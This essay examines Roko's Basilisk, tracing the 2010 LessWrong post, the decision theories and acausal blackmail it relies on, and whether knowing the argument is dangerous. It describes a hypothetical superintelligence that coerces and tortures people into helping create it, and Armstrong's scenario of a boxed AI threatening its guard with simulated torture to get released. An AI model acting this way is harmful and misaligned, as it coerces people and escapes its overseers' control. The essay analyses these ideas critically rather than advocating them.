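# Roko's Basilisk as an information hazard: is it harmful to know about, or only to believe?

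## Roko's 2010 post and the ideas it rests on

Roko's Basilisk is an argument that a future artificial intelligence might punish people who foresaw it and did too little to help create it. A user called Roko posted it on 23 July 2010 on LessWrong, a forum about rationality and artificial intelligence that the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky had founded the year before. If the argument is sound, merely understanding it puts a person in more danger than never having come across it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for about five years, although neither he nor most of the forum's users thought the argument worked.

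People who discuss the case often call Roko's argument an information hazard. The philosopher Nick Bostrom defined that term in a 2011 paper, *Information Hazards*, as a risk that arises when someone spreads, or might spread, true information that could cause harm or help somebody to cause it. Plans for a dangerous weapon are an example. Roko's argument fits this definition badly because most people who have examined it think it is false. LessWrong's users apply the term more loosely, to ideas that may be false. The Alignment Forum, a sister site of LessWrong, defines a basilisk as any information that harms or endangers those who hear it. Even a bad argument could meet that definition if it frightened people enough.

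The word "basilisk" comes from a legendary reptile that kills with a glance. David Langford, a science-fiction writer, borrowed it in his 1988 story "BLIT" for an image that destroys the mind of anyone who looks at it. According to the article *Roko's basilisk* on RationalWiki, a wiki whose editors are openly hostile to LessWrong, a user called jimrandomh pointed out the likeness to Langford's image in a comment on the original post. The article says that people spoke of "the Forbidden Post" for some months, until another user, cousin_it, wrote "Roko's basilisk" in early 2011. The likeness is loose, because Langford's image does its damage at once, whatever the victim thinks of it, whereas Roko's argument could do the threatened damage only through an AI that would have to exist, find out who had understood the argument and decide to act on it.

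### What Roko wrote

Since the post was deleted, most readers have known it through quotations and summaries. Two of the fullest are the Alignment Forum's page, which is friendly to LessWrong, and RationalWiki's article, which is not. They agree on the central passage.

On 22 July 2010, Roko published "Public Choice and the Altruist's Burden", in which he took for granted that the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence (SIAI, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute) was doing the most important work in the world. A good altruist then had to find a way to give the institute everything without feeling guilty about neglecting the people he loved. Roko wrote that some donors' partners had threatened to leave them over the sums involved. The next day he proposed a way out in "Solutions to the Altruist's burden: the Quantum Billionaire Trick", and the argument that became known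 as Roko's Basilisk was one part of it.

Roko asked his readers to imagine a "positive singularity", a runaway growth in machine intelligence that turns out well for humanity and produces a singleton, a single agent with decisive power over the world. This singleton, he wrote, may have "precommitted to punish all potential donors who knew about existential risks" (threats to humanity's survival or its long-term future) but gave less than all their disposable income to reducing them. The prospect of punishment would make people give more, which would make the good outcome more likely. Life after the singularity might then be pleasant for everyone who had ignored the problem and "a living hell for a significant fraction of current existential risk reducers", which he suggested could be the less generous half.

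A reader might respond by giving more, to be safe. But Roko argued that the singleton would have an even stronger motive to punish someone who thinks like this, because the threat influences them. In this account, two pieces of knowledge are dangerous. Knowing about existential risks makes a person liable to punishment, and having thought about the punishment makes them a more likely target, since a threat can influence only someone who has it in mind. Roko conceded that this would be unjust, and called it "the kind of unjust thing that is oh-so-very utilitarian".

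The "trick" in the title was Roko's proposed way to escape punishment. It relies on the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics, in which every possible outcome of a quantum event happens in some branch of reality. A donor firmly commits to giving any lottery winnings to AI research, then buys a ticket. In some branch a version of the donor wins and donates the money, and Roko proposed that this would fulfil the donor's side of the bargain. The scheme also involved deals with unfriendly AIs in other branches. When a commenter asked whether he was actually doing all this, he answered "sure". But a lottery takes in more than it pays out, so averaged over the branches, the ticket raises less for AI research than donating its price would. The donor is safe only if the AI gives full credit for the one branch in which the ticket wins.

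The singleton in the post was meant to be a good one. In 2004 Yudkowsky had proposed that a superintelligent AI should pursue humanity's coherent extrapolated volition, or CEV: what people would want if they "knew more, thought faster", came closer to their own ideals and had shared more of their upbringing. CEV is meant to address the problem that nobody can write down human values completely, and that an AI enforcing one generation's values would leave no room for moral progress. Some people on LessWrong doubted that there was anything to extrapolate. *Objections to Coherent Extrapolated Volition* gives the example of a hunter-gatherer who, in changed circumstances, would want to solve problems in abstract mathematics. It argues that neither set of wants is what he "really" wants, since values change with circumstances. According to RationalWiki, Yudkowsky had described CEV as obsolete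 as of 2004, but people were still discussing it in 2010 as a plan for a "friendly" AI, one that preserves what humans value.

Roko meant his threat as an objection to that plan. He argued that a powerful AI that reasoned like a utilitarian in pursuit of CEV would torture some of its own supporters and harm the values it was supposed to serve, so nobody should build one. In the comments he argued for replacing CEV with "something that can't use negative incentives on x-risk reducers". When another user objected that threats of torture would sooner bring a mob to SIAI's gates than a donation, Roko replied that he was on the side of the mob. Many later writers repeated his claim that such an AI would torture people but left out his conclusion that nobody should build it, and so turned an objection to Yudkowsky's project into an appeal for money on its behalf.

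### Why an AI might punish acts already past

By the time a singleton exists, people have already donated or not, and punishing them cannot change what they did. Roko's explanation of why it would punish them anyway came from decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose, and in particular from the debate over Newcomb's problem.

In that puzzle, a being called Omega, which predicts people's choices almost perfectly, sets out two boxes. A transparent box holds $1,000, and an opaque box holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. The player may take both boxes or only the opaque one. Before the player chooses, Omega puts the million in the opaque box if it predicts that the player will take only that box. Otherwise, it leaves the box empty.

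Causal decision theory (CDT) recommends the act with the best causal effects. Omega has already filled the boxes, so taking both yields $1,000 more whether or not the million is there, and a CDT agent takes both. CDT agents nearly always leave with $1,000, while people who take one box nearly always leave with a million. If Omega is right with probability *p*, people who take one box receive *p* × $1,000,000 on average, and people who take both receive $1,000 + (1 − *p*) × $1,000,000. One-boxers do better whenever *p* is above 0.5005, which is only slightly better than a coin toss. Defenders of CDT reply that this compares two kinds of people, and that any one person facing the filled boxes still gains $1,000 by taking both.

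Yudkowsky's alternative, timeless decision theory (TDT), starts from the question of how Omega could know what the player will choose. If Omega predicts the choice by working through something like the player's own reasoning, then the same reasoning happens in both Omega's model and the player's head. A TDT agent chooses as if it settled the result of that reasoning in both places, so it takes one box and gets the million.

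CDT and TDT split the same way in the prisoner's dilemma, which needs no supernatural predictor. In the Alignment Forum's version, two players get $10 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets $15 and the other player gets nothing. When an agent plays against an exact copy of itself, a CDT agent treats the copy's move as independent of its own. It defects because it would get $15 instead of $10 if the copy cooperated, and $1 instead of nothing if the copy defected. But because copies make the same move, the only possible results are $10 each or $1 each, so a TDT agent cooperates.

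The cryptographer Wei Dai then developed updateless decision theory (UDT). A UDT agent works out which policy (a complete rule for what to do after any observation) would have been best to adopt from the start, and follows that policy rather than choosing the act that is best now. TDT, UDT and the later functional decision theory (FDT) make up the family of logical decision theories. TDT and UDT were unfinished when Roko relied on them. Yudkowsky's 120-page paper on TDT left the formal statement of the algorithm for later, and UDT also lacks a full formal version, according to the Alignment Forum's page.

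Roko's argument also relies on precommitment. An agent precommits when it binds itself in advance to an action that it may later have no reason to take. A firm might sign a contract with heavy penalties for breaking it, so that its partners can rely on the firm even if the deal becomes unprofitable. An agent can also bind itself to carry out a threat, even one it would lose by carrying out. An agent that follows UDT doesn't need a separate act of binding, because it sticks to the policy that looked best at the outset, even when a particular action under that policy brings it no benefit.

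Two agents that can predict each other and precommit to actions can in principle strike a bargain without communicating, even if they live centuries apart. In acausal trade, each agent predicts that the other will help only if it receives help in return, so both help. Acausal blackmail works the same way, but with a threat instead of an offer.

The Alignment Forum's illustration has an earlier agent, Alice, and a later one, Bob. Alice knows Bob's source code exactly, so she can see that he will do things she likes if she leaves him a large sum of money and things she dislikes if she does not. Bob does not exist yet and has sent her nothing, but if she is certain that he will exist, her knowledge of his code seems to force her to pay. If Bob were a CDT agent, there would be no threat, because he would regard Alice's decision as past and waste nothing on punishing it, and Alice could see that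 in his code too. A Bob who follows TDT or UDT can recognise that Alice, by modelling him accurately, has in effect run a copy of his reasoning, so their decisions are correlated. Roko put the donors in Alice's place and the singleton in Bob's.

The threatener in this pattern need not be a computer. *The Hour I First Believed* (2018), an April Fools' Day essay on Slate Star Codex that draws on acausal trade, puts God in that role and opens by warning readers that they may be increasing God's power to blackmail them.

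Related ideas predate Roko's post. *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life* traces the idea of using simulations or acausal trade to sway a future AI to Rolf Nelson, who wrote about it on the SL4 message board in 2007. Nelson wanted people to influence the AI, the reverse of Roko's scenario. In February 2010 Stuart Armstrong published "The AI in a box boxes you" on LessWrong. In that post, an AI kept in isolation tells its guard that it will create and torture many copies of him unless he lets it out, and that he may be one of the copies. A guard who cannot tell himself apart from 999 copies would have to put his chance of being the original at one in a thousand. Roko did not use this argument, and the donors in his scenario do not doubt that they are in the real world. A second post by Armstrong, in March, was closer to Roko's. It presented acausal blackmail as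 a consequence of TDT, as Yudkowsky had described the theory at an SIAI workshop. According to RationalWiki, people inside SIAI, where Roko was an intern, were already discussing something like the basilisk by July.

### The premises in order

Freethought Blogs' *Explaining Roko's Basilisk* (2020) identifies at least four premises that are nearly unique to LessWrong, and uses them to explain why the argument sounds so strange to everyone else. A fuller list has six premises, all of which people outside the forum dispute to some degree, especially those about copies, decision theory and foresight.

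1. A superintelligent AI will arrive and gain decisive power over the world. Few people outside LessWrong and its neighbours entertained this in 2010. Many more do now, though they disagree about the date and about whether one system would end up in control.

2. The AI will value having arrived earlier. Roko's benevolent singleton would, because about 150,000 people die every day whom it might have saved; at that rate a year's delay costs almost 55 million lives. To get from there to punishment, one has to assume that donations really do bring the date forward. The novelist Charles Stross doubts that anybody alive now has more than a very indirect influence on an AI that improves itself through many generations from a simple seed program. Blaming such people, he suggests, would be like punishing Hitler's great-great-grandmother. One also has to assume that a good AI would set the torture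 of a few against the lives of many. Plenty of moral philosophers reject that sort of arithmetic, and Yudkowsky denied that an AI which tortured people could count as friendly.

3. The AI can identify the people who fell short, or reconstruct them. For donors who are still alive, ordinary records might be enough. For the dead it would have to build a simulation, and RationalWiki's article objects that the necessary data will have vanished beyond recovery. *Roko's basilisk may work on humans*, a post by a LessWrong user who takes the threat seriously, suggests some cheaper methods. The AI might search the internet for people who had considered and defied it, or simulate roughly average minds having the same thoughts. The cruder the simulation, however, the less reason anyone has to see himself in it.

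4. Harm to a copy matters to the original. The journalist Tom Chivers, in a passage quoted by West Coast Stat Views' *I probably should have worked in a Matrix reference* (2026), explains the thought behind this: a perfect copy of your mind would essentially be you, so that making one amounts to bringing you back to life. Yudkowsky holds a view of this kind. The blog's own author cannot see why it should terrify anyone that a simulated character shares his name. If people do not care about their copies, the threat has no hold on them and the AI gains nothing by making it. A defender of the argument has two ways round the difficulty. The AI might arrive while the donor is still alive, or the donor might care about the copy simply as another victim. Mitchell Porter, a LessWrong user, invented a case of the latter sort in which an AI named Egbert will torture puppies unless Tom Carmody of New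 York buys the complete works of Robert Sheckley. Tom himself is in no danger, and the threat may still move him.

5. The AI reasons by a logical decision theory. CDT has more adherents than any other theory among working decision theorists, and an AI that followed it would see no point in punishing anyone for a decision already made. The argument therefore needs a theory that most specialists do not accept to be the one that a superintelligence would adopt.

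6. People can foresee all this well enough for the threat to reach them. Alice had Bob's source code, whereas a human donor has a rough story about a machine that nobody has designed. RationalWiki's article compares the task to an ant's modelling a human being. "Foresee" is also a vague word. A person may know the argument, in the sense of having understood it, without modelling the AI's reasoning in any detail. Somebody else may believe that the threat is real, and yet not be disposed to comply with it. Roko's passage runs these states together in the phrase "thinking like that".

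Later versions of the argument change these premises. Felton (2025), in *Roko's Basilisk*, quotes the line about donors but then describes an AI that may punish anyone who knew about it and failed to do what they could. Chivers describes torture that lasts for billions of subjective years. In the central passage of Roko's post, by contrast, the singleton targets people who knew about existential risks, and it wants money from them.

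*Roko's basilisk may work on humans* describes a version that it calls the most prevalent on LessWrong, and which departs further from the original. This version replaces CEV with an AI that has some simple goal it can achieve only if it exists. Such an AI would punish people in order to exist in more possible worlds. Because this version doesn't assume that the AI is kind, it avoids the objection that a benevolent machine would not torture its supporters. Giving up CEV, as Roko recommended, would do nothing to prevent this AI, since CEV was never its goal.

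## Four answers to whether knowing the argument is dangerous

Roko's argument could harm a person in two ways. A future AI might punish them, or a copy of them, as Roko described, or they might lie awake worrying about it, even if no such AI is ever built. Writers on the episode use the word "dangerous" for both, and they disagree about how a person must engage with the argument before either harm becomes possible.

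It helps to separate four states of mind. A student who can correctly repeat the argument from an encyclopedia entry on the basilisk *knows* it. A decision theorist who works out, step by step, how a particular AI would reason about a particular donor is *modelling* the AI, perhaps without expecting any such AI to exist. A donor who concludes that a future AI will punish people like her *believes* the argument, even if her picture of the AI is very rough. A man who would double his monthly donation because of the threat is *complying*. He doesn't have to believe the threat is real, since a one-in-a-thousand chance may be enough to move him.

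A person must know at least the outline of the argument to reach any of the other three states, but those three can occur separately. So the claim that it is dangerous to "think about" the basilisk has several meanings, and a person can accept one and reject the rest.

### Thinking it through is enough

Roko had warned that a donor who gives more to avoid punishment becomes a more likely target, because she has shown that threats work on her. A second line of reasoning leads to the same conclusion. A threat that arrives without any message depends on the victim's ability to predict the threatener, and someone who has thought the argument through can do that better than someone who has never heard of it.

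Strictly, Roko's remark applies only to people who take the threat into account, but some of his readers felt that reading about it was enough. According to RationalWiki's article, *Roko's basilisk*, commenters complained that the post had made the AI more likely to punish them. The AI would know that they had read it, and would punish them more severely for being aware of the danger and still not giving all their income. In their eyes, not knowing about the threat had been an excuse, and the post had taken it away. RationalWiki's editors are summarising a thread that Yudkowsky deleted, and they do not say how many commenters felt this way.

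People can hold this view without thinking that punishment is likely. Roko returned briefly to LessWrong a few months later and wrote that he wished he had never learned about any of these ideas. He thought they had given him the means to do himself potentially enormous harm through a moment's carelessness, and he put the probability at about one in 500. If the punishment is bad enough, even a one-in-500 chance of it makes reading the post a serious risk.

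Yudkowsky's reply is the best-known statement that thinking about the idea can be dangerous. Roko had reported that someone at SIAI was having terrible nightmares about it. Yudkowsky quoted this, called Roko an idiot, and told him in capital letters not to think "in sufficient detail" about superintelligences that are considering whether to blackmail him. He wrote that doing so was "the only possible thing which gives them a motive to follow through".

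In the example of acausal blackmail, Alice, the earlier agent, could give Bob, the later agent, a reason to punish by studying him closely enough. Suppose first that Alice has only a vague idea of Bob. She imagines some later agent who might punish her, and she decides whether to pay. Her decision doesn't depend on what the real Bob is like, so he gains nothing by being an agent that punishes. Now suppose that Alice has Bob's source code and the patience to work through it. She will find out whether he is an agent that punishes. If he is, she may pay, and if he isn't, she will keep her money. Her payment now depends on what Bob is really like, which gives him a reason to be the kind of agent that punishes.

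In the same comment Yudkowsky described what he called an "obvious equilibrium", a stable pattern of behaviour in which people make every acausal trade that benefits both sides and ignore all acausal blackmail. If blackmailers knew that everyone behaved this way, Alice could safely study Bob as closely as she liked, because he would know that she would never give in. But TDT was unfinished, and nobody had proved that an agent following it would behave this way. Until somebody did, Yudkowsky wanted people to avoid thinking about distant blackmailers in detail and to leave any worthwhile acausal trade to a friendly AI. He suggested that such an AI might also cancel out whatever blackmailers gained from their threats, so that no superintelligence would have a motive to make them.

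Eliezer Yudkowsky doubted that anyone foolish enough to think in detail about a blackmailing superintelligence knew enough to do it, and he wasn't sure that he did. He still told onlookers that Roko had done something that "potentially gives superintelligences an increased motive to do extremely evil things".

Yudkowsky's comment and Roko's post differ on who is at risk. A donor in 2010 might have known about existential risks, given half of what she could spare and never imagined that anybody would punish her for it. Roko's singleton may have precommitted to punish her. By Yudkowsky's reasoning, no AI would have a motive to, because she had not thought about any blackmailer. If she then read Roko's post, understood it roughly and gave a little more to be safe, Roko would say that she had made things worse for herself. Yudkowsky's comment implies that she would still be safe, since a rough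 understanding is not "sufficient detail". The two would agree that she was in danger only if she somehow worked out the AI's reasoning in full and was willing to act on it.

Roko and Yudkowsky were also thinking about different AIs. Roko meant a benevolent singleton that pursued CEV, and he wanted people to change the plan for building it. Yudkowsky later wrote that it was obvious to him that no AI built on CEV would torture people for having heard Roko's idea. He had ignored that part of the scenario almost automatically and reacted to the whole class of similar threats. A new design for friendly AI would not prevent a threat from some other superintelligence, so Yudkowsky's advice in 2010 was about what people should think rather than what they should build.

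### Only believers who would comply are at risk

In July 2014 David Auerbach, a technology columnist for the online magazine Slate, argued in *The Most Terrifying Thought Experiment of All Time* that the basilisk is dangerous only to people who believe all of its preconditions and also "commit to making the two-box deal" with it.

The deal is Auerbach's own adaptation of Newcomb's problem. The reader may unknowingly be living in a simulation that the AI is running. The AI offers two boxes and wants the reader to take both, which stands for devoting one's life to helping create it. A reader who takes only Box B will find eternal torment inside. Roko's post contained no boxes, and its AI was supposed to be good, whereas Auerbach describes the AI as "somewhat malevolent".

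In this account, a commitment to timeless decision theory (TDT) makes a person vulnerable. "The problem isn't with the Basilisk itself, but with you," Auerbach writes. He shows how far such a commitment can go with a variant of Newcomb's problem adapted from Gary Drescher's book *Good and Real*. The alien opens Box B and shows the player that it is empty. A follower of TDT should still take only the empty box, because she may be the simulated player whose choice determines what the real player will find. A person who would do that might also spend her life working for an AI that does not exist yet. If the AI could predict that blackmail would make her help, it would have a reason to blackmail her, so for her, thinking about the deal does make it more likely.

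Readers who reject the theories and feel no temptation to serve a future machine face no threat. Auerbach thought at least some members of LessWrong met his conditions, and that for them the basilisk was literally forbidden knowledge. He did not expect Yudkowsky's institute to build either the basilisk or a friendly AI. He also thought the risk to mental health was limited to people who had already accepted Yudkowsky's ideas.

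RationalWiki's editors strengthen this case by suggesting that treating a simulated copy as yourself is an arbitrary choice in situations like this one, and that it gives anyone able to make copies considerable power over you. Many of the people upset by the basilisk seem to have thought of copies this way. The editors also compare the simulated victim to a voodoo doll, which can injure only a true believer. In both cases, the threatener has this power only because of what the victim believes.

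Auerbach requires both belief and commitment, and the second condition matters a good deal. The AI gains nothing by threatening a person who believes in it but will never yield to a threat. A person who gives everything loses his money, but the AI has no reason to punish him. The punishment would fall on people between these two, who give more because of the threat but still not enough. That fits Roko's guess that the victims might be the less generous half of those who were already working to reduce existential risk.

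### Nobody will be punished, though some people have suffered

Most of the LessWrong users who discussed Roko's argument rejected it outright. They usually objected that once the AI existed, torturing people for past decisions would only waste resources. RationalWiki's article, though hostile to the forum, says that the deleted comments contained extensive refutations. Some people in the thread therefore feared that reading the post had made them targets, while others explained why it could not have.

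If the second group is right, no state of mind puts anyone in danger of punishment. Even someone who knew the argument, modeled the AI as well as a human can, and believed every word would lose nothing except any savings she gave away.

Yudkowsky came to say much the same about this particular argument. In a statement quoted in RationalWiki's article, he put the probability that a friendly AI would torture people for failing to help it exist at about zero, and added that if he had ever expected a design to behave like that, he would have built a different AI. On Reddit in 2014 he went beyond friendly AIs. One of several obstacles he named was that a blackmailer would rather have its victims believe in the threat than spend resources on carrying it out. As far as he could tell, nobody on Earth had the knowledge needed to make themselves a target, even if they were trying to. In 2010 he had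 been unsure whether he knew the "sufficient detail", but by 2014 he was confident that neither he nor anyone else did. So far as he knew, Roko's Basilisk did not work and had never caught anybody.

Another argument for the same answer starts from how little anyone knows about future AIs. A reader of Roko's post has learned of one possible superintelligence out of an astronomical number. RationalWiki's editors conclude that, in practice, she knows no more about what future AIs will want than she did before. If so, reading the post did not change her prospects.

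On this view the only harm is distress, which begins when someone reads the argument and does not depend on any AI. When Yudkowsky deleted the post, he left a notice saying it had caused "actual psychological damage to at least some readers". RationalWiki's editors report that distressed LessWrong readers emailed them for help because theirs was almost the only site discussing the subject. They also say that some people suffered badly even though they were fairly sure the idea was silly.

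That last observation conflicts with Auerbach's view that only believers would suffer. Someone who knows Roko's argument and thinks it false may still be unable to stop worrying about it, just as a person may fear flying while knowing how rarely airliners crash. How to help such a person also depends on whether the harm is distress or punishment. RationalWiki's article recommends a therapist, which is sensible for someone with an irrational fear but would be of little use to someone whom a superintelligence was really going to torture.

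### A hazard whether or not it is true

Yudkowsky thought Roko's version of the argument, with its benevolent singleton, was plainly wrong, but he did not think that made the post safe to publish. In his 2014 account, he said he had deleted it because he feared that some unknown variant might be a real hazard. Roko's version was close to a large family of other possible arguments, and he could not rule out that somebody would find one that survived the obvious objections.

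He also argued that nobody stood to gain from reading Roko's post. Most dangerous information has some use. Research on a virus, for example, may help one person make a weapon and another make a vaccine, so a scientist deciding whether to publish can weigh the benefits against the risk. Suppose that reading about Roko's idea is worth *b* to a reader, that some version of it has a probability *p* of working, and that a working version would do harm *H*. On average the reader gains only if *b* is greater than *p* × *H*. If *b* is zero, the reader can't gain on average for any *p* above zero, however small. Yudkowsky could therefore say that the probability of the argument being true was irrelevant to whether Roko should have posted it.

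This also explains why Yudkowsky was so angry with Roko. Roko thought the idea might work and would put people who had thought of it at risk, yet he posted it on a public forum. By his own reasoning he was endangering his readers, even if Yudkowsky considered the scenario absurd. Yudkowsky compared this with Langford's story "BLIT", in which vandals spray a mind-destroying image on walls and let a computer guide them so that they never see it themselves. He thought common decency, and professional ethics for experts, required people not to spread potential hazards of this kind. Anyone who follows that rule has to decide how to treat an idea before knowing whether it is sound.

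A person can consistently hold that Roko's argument threatens nobody and that Roko should not have posted it. Yudkowsky stated both views in a single Reddit comment. He described the main obstacles to the basilisk "with some reluctance", because a reader who knew why the argument failed might see how to repair it, and he kept some further obstacles to himself. A chemist might similarly regret seeing a faulty recipe for explosives on a public website, even if she were certain it wouldn't work, because a reader who learns which step is wrong is closer to a working recipe. Other LessWrong users agreed that the argument failed, but thought this was a good reason to discuss it openly.

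Yudkowsky's 2010 deletion notice had already combined the two positions. He hoped that everything in the post was false, and said that the damage to readers would justify removing it even so. His angry comment from 2010 fits his later account less well. In the comment he wrote as though thinking about blackmailers in detail was itself the danger, while in 2014 he was worried about versions of the argument that nobody had found. The two accounts are consistent if only an undiscovered version would supply the "sufficient detail" he mentioned in the comment. But someone who had read only the comment could reasonably have concluded that he thought the threat was real.

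### Where the answers part

The fear of punishment assumes an AI that would inflict harm even after the decision it wanted to influence had been made. Roko assumes this, as do the commenters who felt he had singled them out, and Auerbach's committed believers are in danger only if such an AI is possible. If no AI would ever have a reason to behave this way, knowing or believing the argument has no effect on whether a reader is punished. The remaining concerns are the distress it causes and Yudkowsky's worry that he had overlooked some variant.

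Even if an AI might carry out the threat, the answers differ on which state of mind would give it a reason to punish someone. Suppose a LessWrong member has read the post, half believes it and has firmly decided not to change her donations. Roko's singleton might punish her because she knew about existential risks and gave less than everything. By the standard in Yudkowsky's 2010 comment, she is safe unless she has modelled the AI in detail. Auerbach would also count her as safe, because she has not committed herself to the deal.

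According to RationalWiki's article, Yudkowsky remarked in the original discussion that one could just as reasonably imagine an AI that opposed Roko's. If that AI would punish people for obeying Roko's, a frightened reader could not make herself safe simply by obeying. Whether the two threats cancel out depends on how likely each AI is and how much anyone can know about that.

Auerbach and RationalWiki's editors disagree about whom the argument distresses. Choosing between their accounts requires finding out what the people concerned thought and felt. Decision theory has no bearing on how many people the argument has distressed or whether they believed it.

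The case for treating the post as a hazard also depends on what suppression does. Yudkowsky's reasoning supports deleting it only if deletion keeps people away from the idea without harming them. A ban might draw in readers who would never have noticed the original, or hide the rebuttals from people who were already frightened. In either case, someone who shared all his fears about unknown variants could still conclude that he should have left the post up.

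## Would a future AI have a reason to carry out the punishment?

The usual objection on LessWrong to Roko's argument was that the singleton would come into existence too late to affect donations. Torturing the donors would use up resources without increasing what they had given, so an AI that follows causal decision theory (CDT) would not do it.

Such an AI could not make the threat credible by precommitting to it. A CDT agent will bind itself when doing so has good effects. Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, imagine offering one a contract that forces it to take a single box in Newcomb's problem. If the offer comes before the predictor has made her prediction, the agent signs, because signing makes her likely to fill the box. Once she has filled the boxes and left, signing no longer benefits the agent. Roko's singleton can't bind itself before it exists, and by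 then the donors have already decided. Its designers could build in a disposition to punish, but then the threat would be theirs, and they could equally well leave that disposition out.

Human blackmailers sometimes carry out a threat that has failed, so that the next victim will believe them. A singleton would have little use for such a reputation, because it would already hold decisive power and nobody could make it arrive any sooner.

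### Keeping a bargain after the fact

The prisoner's dilemma between copies gives some reason to doubt this objection, because it suggests that acting for the sake of a decision somebody has already made is not always foolish. Suppose the two copies play fifty years apart, for the same payoffs as before: $10 each if both cooperate, $1 each if both defect, and $15 for a lone defector while the other gets nothing. The earlier copy writes down her move and seals it in an envelope, and the later copy must choose before opening it.

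The later copy cannot change what is in the envelope, so under causal decision theory she should defect. But the earlier copy reasoned exactly the same way, so the envelope holds "defect" and each of them gets $1. Copies who cooperate get $10 each, even though the later one could apparently have gotten $5 more by defecting.

The players don't have to be perfect copies. Suppose they make the same move with probability *r*. Cooperating then earns 10*r* dollars on average, and defecting earns *r* + 15(1 − *r*), so a player who expects the other to match her choice at that rate does better by cooperating when *r* is above 0.625. Theorists disagree about whether correlation is enough to justify cooperating, or whether the two choices have to come from the same reasoning.

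On Reddit in 2014, Yudkowsky called the AI's lack of incentive to follow through on the threat the "most blatant obstacle" to Roko's Basilisk. But he pointed out that most theories which recommend cooperation in a one-shot prisoner's dilemma also cast doubt on that obstacle. If an agent can have a reason to keep its side of a bargain after the other side has performed, it might also have a reason to carry out a threat after the victim has refused.

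Philosophers had met a similar difficulty with nuclear deterrence, where a country may want to be sincerely ready to retaliate even though retaliating would do it no good. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle, from 1983, poses the difficulty for one person. A billionaire will pay you a million dollars if, at midnight, you intend to drink a toxin the next afternoon that will make you painfully ill for a day. You will receive the money before the time comes to drink, and you will keep it even if you change your mind. Kavka argued that a rational person could not form the intention, because she would know that she would have no reason to drink. David Gauthier replied that someone who sincerely forms the intention ought to drink, because drinking keeps to a commitment that has made her life go better.

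On Kavka's view, an AI that will gain nothing from torturing donors cannot intend to torture them. On Gauthier's view, it might do so, provided the intention had benefited it. But the person in the puzzle forms her intention before she collects the money, whereas the AI's intention would have to bring in donations before the AI existed. That could happen only if the donors correctly predicted the intention.

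### Cooperating does not mean giving in

Suppose Alice, the earlier agent, knows the source code of Bob, the later one. Her payment would cost her $100 and be worth $100 to Bob. Punishing her would cost Bob $5 and be as bad for Alice as losing $1,000.

| | Alice pays if she sees that Bob would punish her | Alice never pays |
|---|---|---|
| **Bob punishes people who do not pay** | Bob gains $100, Alice loses $100 | Bob loses $5, Alice loses $1,000 |
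| **Bob never punishes** | Nothing happens | Nothing happens |

If Alice yields to threats, Bob does best by being a punisher. If she never pays, punishing costs him $5 and gains him nothing, so he does better by leaving her alone. The table has two stable combinations, in which neither could gain by changing strategy alone: Bob threatens and Alice pays, or Alice never pays and Bob never punishes. Roko's argument assumes that the AI and the donors will end up in the first.

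Being willing to cooperate with a copy does not commit Alice to paying Bob. Copies cooperate because they all gain from it. Oesterheld's *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* describes a twenty-player game, adapted from one that Douglas Hofstadter devised in 1983, in which each player can either add $2 to everybody else's payoff or take $5 for herself. If all twenty think alike, they each get $38 by giving or $5 by taking, so a player who reasons that her choice will be everyone's choice has $33 to gain by giving. The same reasoning favours refusing when Alice applies it to Bob's threat. She loses $100 if she is an agent that pays, but if she is an agent that refuses, a Bob who can foresee this has no reason to threaten her and she loses nothing.

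Yudkowsky and Soares, former colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), describe a case of this kind, which they call mechanical blackmail. A blackmailer has information that would cost her and her victim $1,000,000 each if it were published. She has written a program that will publish it unless the victim wires her $1,000 within 24 hours, and she cannot stop the program once it is running. She can predict the victim's response perfectly, and she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

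A CDT agent that receives the blackmail letter pays, because at that point paying loses $1,000 and refusing loses $1,000,000. The blackmailer foresees this, so she can safely target the agent. An agent following functional decision theory (FDT) considers what would happen if its decision procedure chose to pay or to refuse. If the procedure chose to pay, the blackmailer would send the letter and the agent would lose $1,000. If it chose to refuse, she would never send the letter, so the FDT agent refuses.

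The result depends on how often the blackmailer makes mistakes. Suppose that she wrongly expects a refuser to pay in 0.09% of cases. An agent that refuses then loses $1,000,000 in 0.09% of cases, or $900 on average, while an agent that pays always loses $1,000. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that the agent should refuse even after receiving the letter. Above an error rate of 0.1%, the same calculation favors paying. (They give 0.011% as a rate at which the agent pays, which looks like a slip for 0.11%, because at 0.011% refusing would cost only $110 on average.) Whether an FDT agent refuses therefore depends on how often people who refuse suffer anyway, and how badly, rather than on a rule against paying blackmailers. If the punishment were a thousand times worse, refusing would be the better policy only if the blackmailer's error rate were below one in a million.

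David Auerbach wrote in Slate that the danger was to readers committed to timeless decision theory (TDT), the forerunner of FDT. But if TDT works the way Yudkowsky and Soares think FDT does, someone who follows it consistently would be a poor target for an AI that predicts accurately. A CDT reasoner who had somehow become convinced that the AI would punish her would be a better target, because she would pay now in the belief that this would cause her to be safe later.

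Evidential decision theory (EDT), which recommends the act an agent would be happiest to learn it had performed, does badly against another kind of extortion. In "XOR blackmail", a homeowner has heard a rumour that termites have done $1,000,000 of damage to her house. An honest predictor, who knows whether the rumour is true, sends her a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if the house is sound and she will pay, or if the house has termites and she will not. Once she has the letter, paying would mean that the house is sound, so an EDT agent pays.

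But paying does not affect whether a house has termites. If one house in ten has them, homeowners who pay have infested houses as often as homeowners who refuse, and also lose $1,000 in the other nine cases. In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (*The Journal of Philosophy*, 2020), Levinstein and Soares argued that both CDT and EDT face counterexamples that FDT solves. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2017), which announced an earlier version of the article, XOR blackmail is the counterexample that defeats EDT. A frightened reader of Roko's post might reason like the homeowner who pays, and give money because giving would be a sign that the AI would spare her.

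### Being believed is cheaper than punishing

So far Alice has been able to see what Bob would really do. If she can't, Bob would do better to let her believe that he would punish her and then do nothing. Yudkowsky compared a blackmailing AI that never carries out the torture to a player in a prisoner's dilemma who persuades her opponent that she will cooperate if he does, and then defects.

Suppose a thousand people like Alice believe that Bob will punish them if they don't pay, and 400 of them pay him a total of $40,000. Punishing the other 600 would cost him $3,000, so he makes more money by bluffing. This is true however many people pay, as long as they can't tell whether he is bluffing. Carrying out the threat would be worth the cost only if people could tell, and paid only if he meant it.

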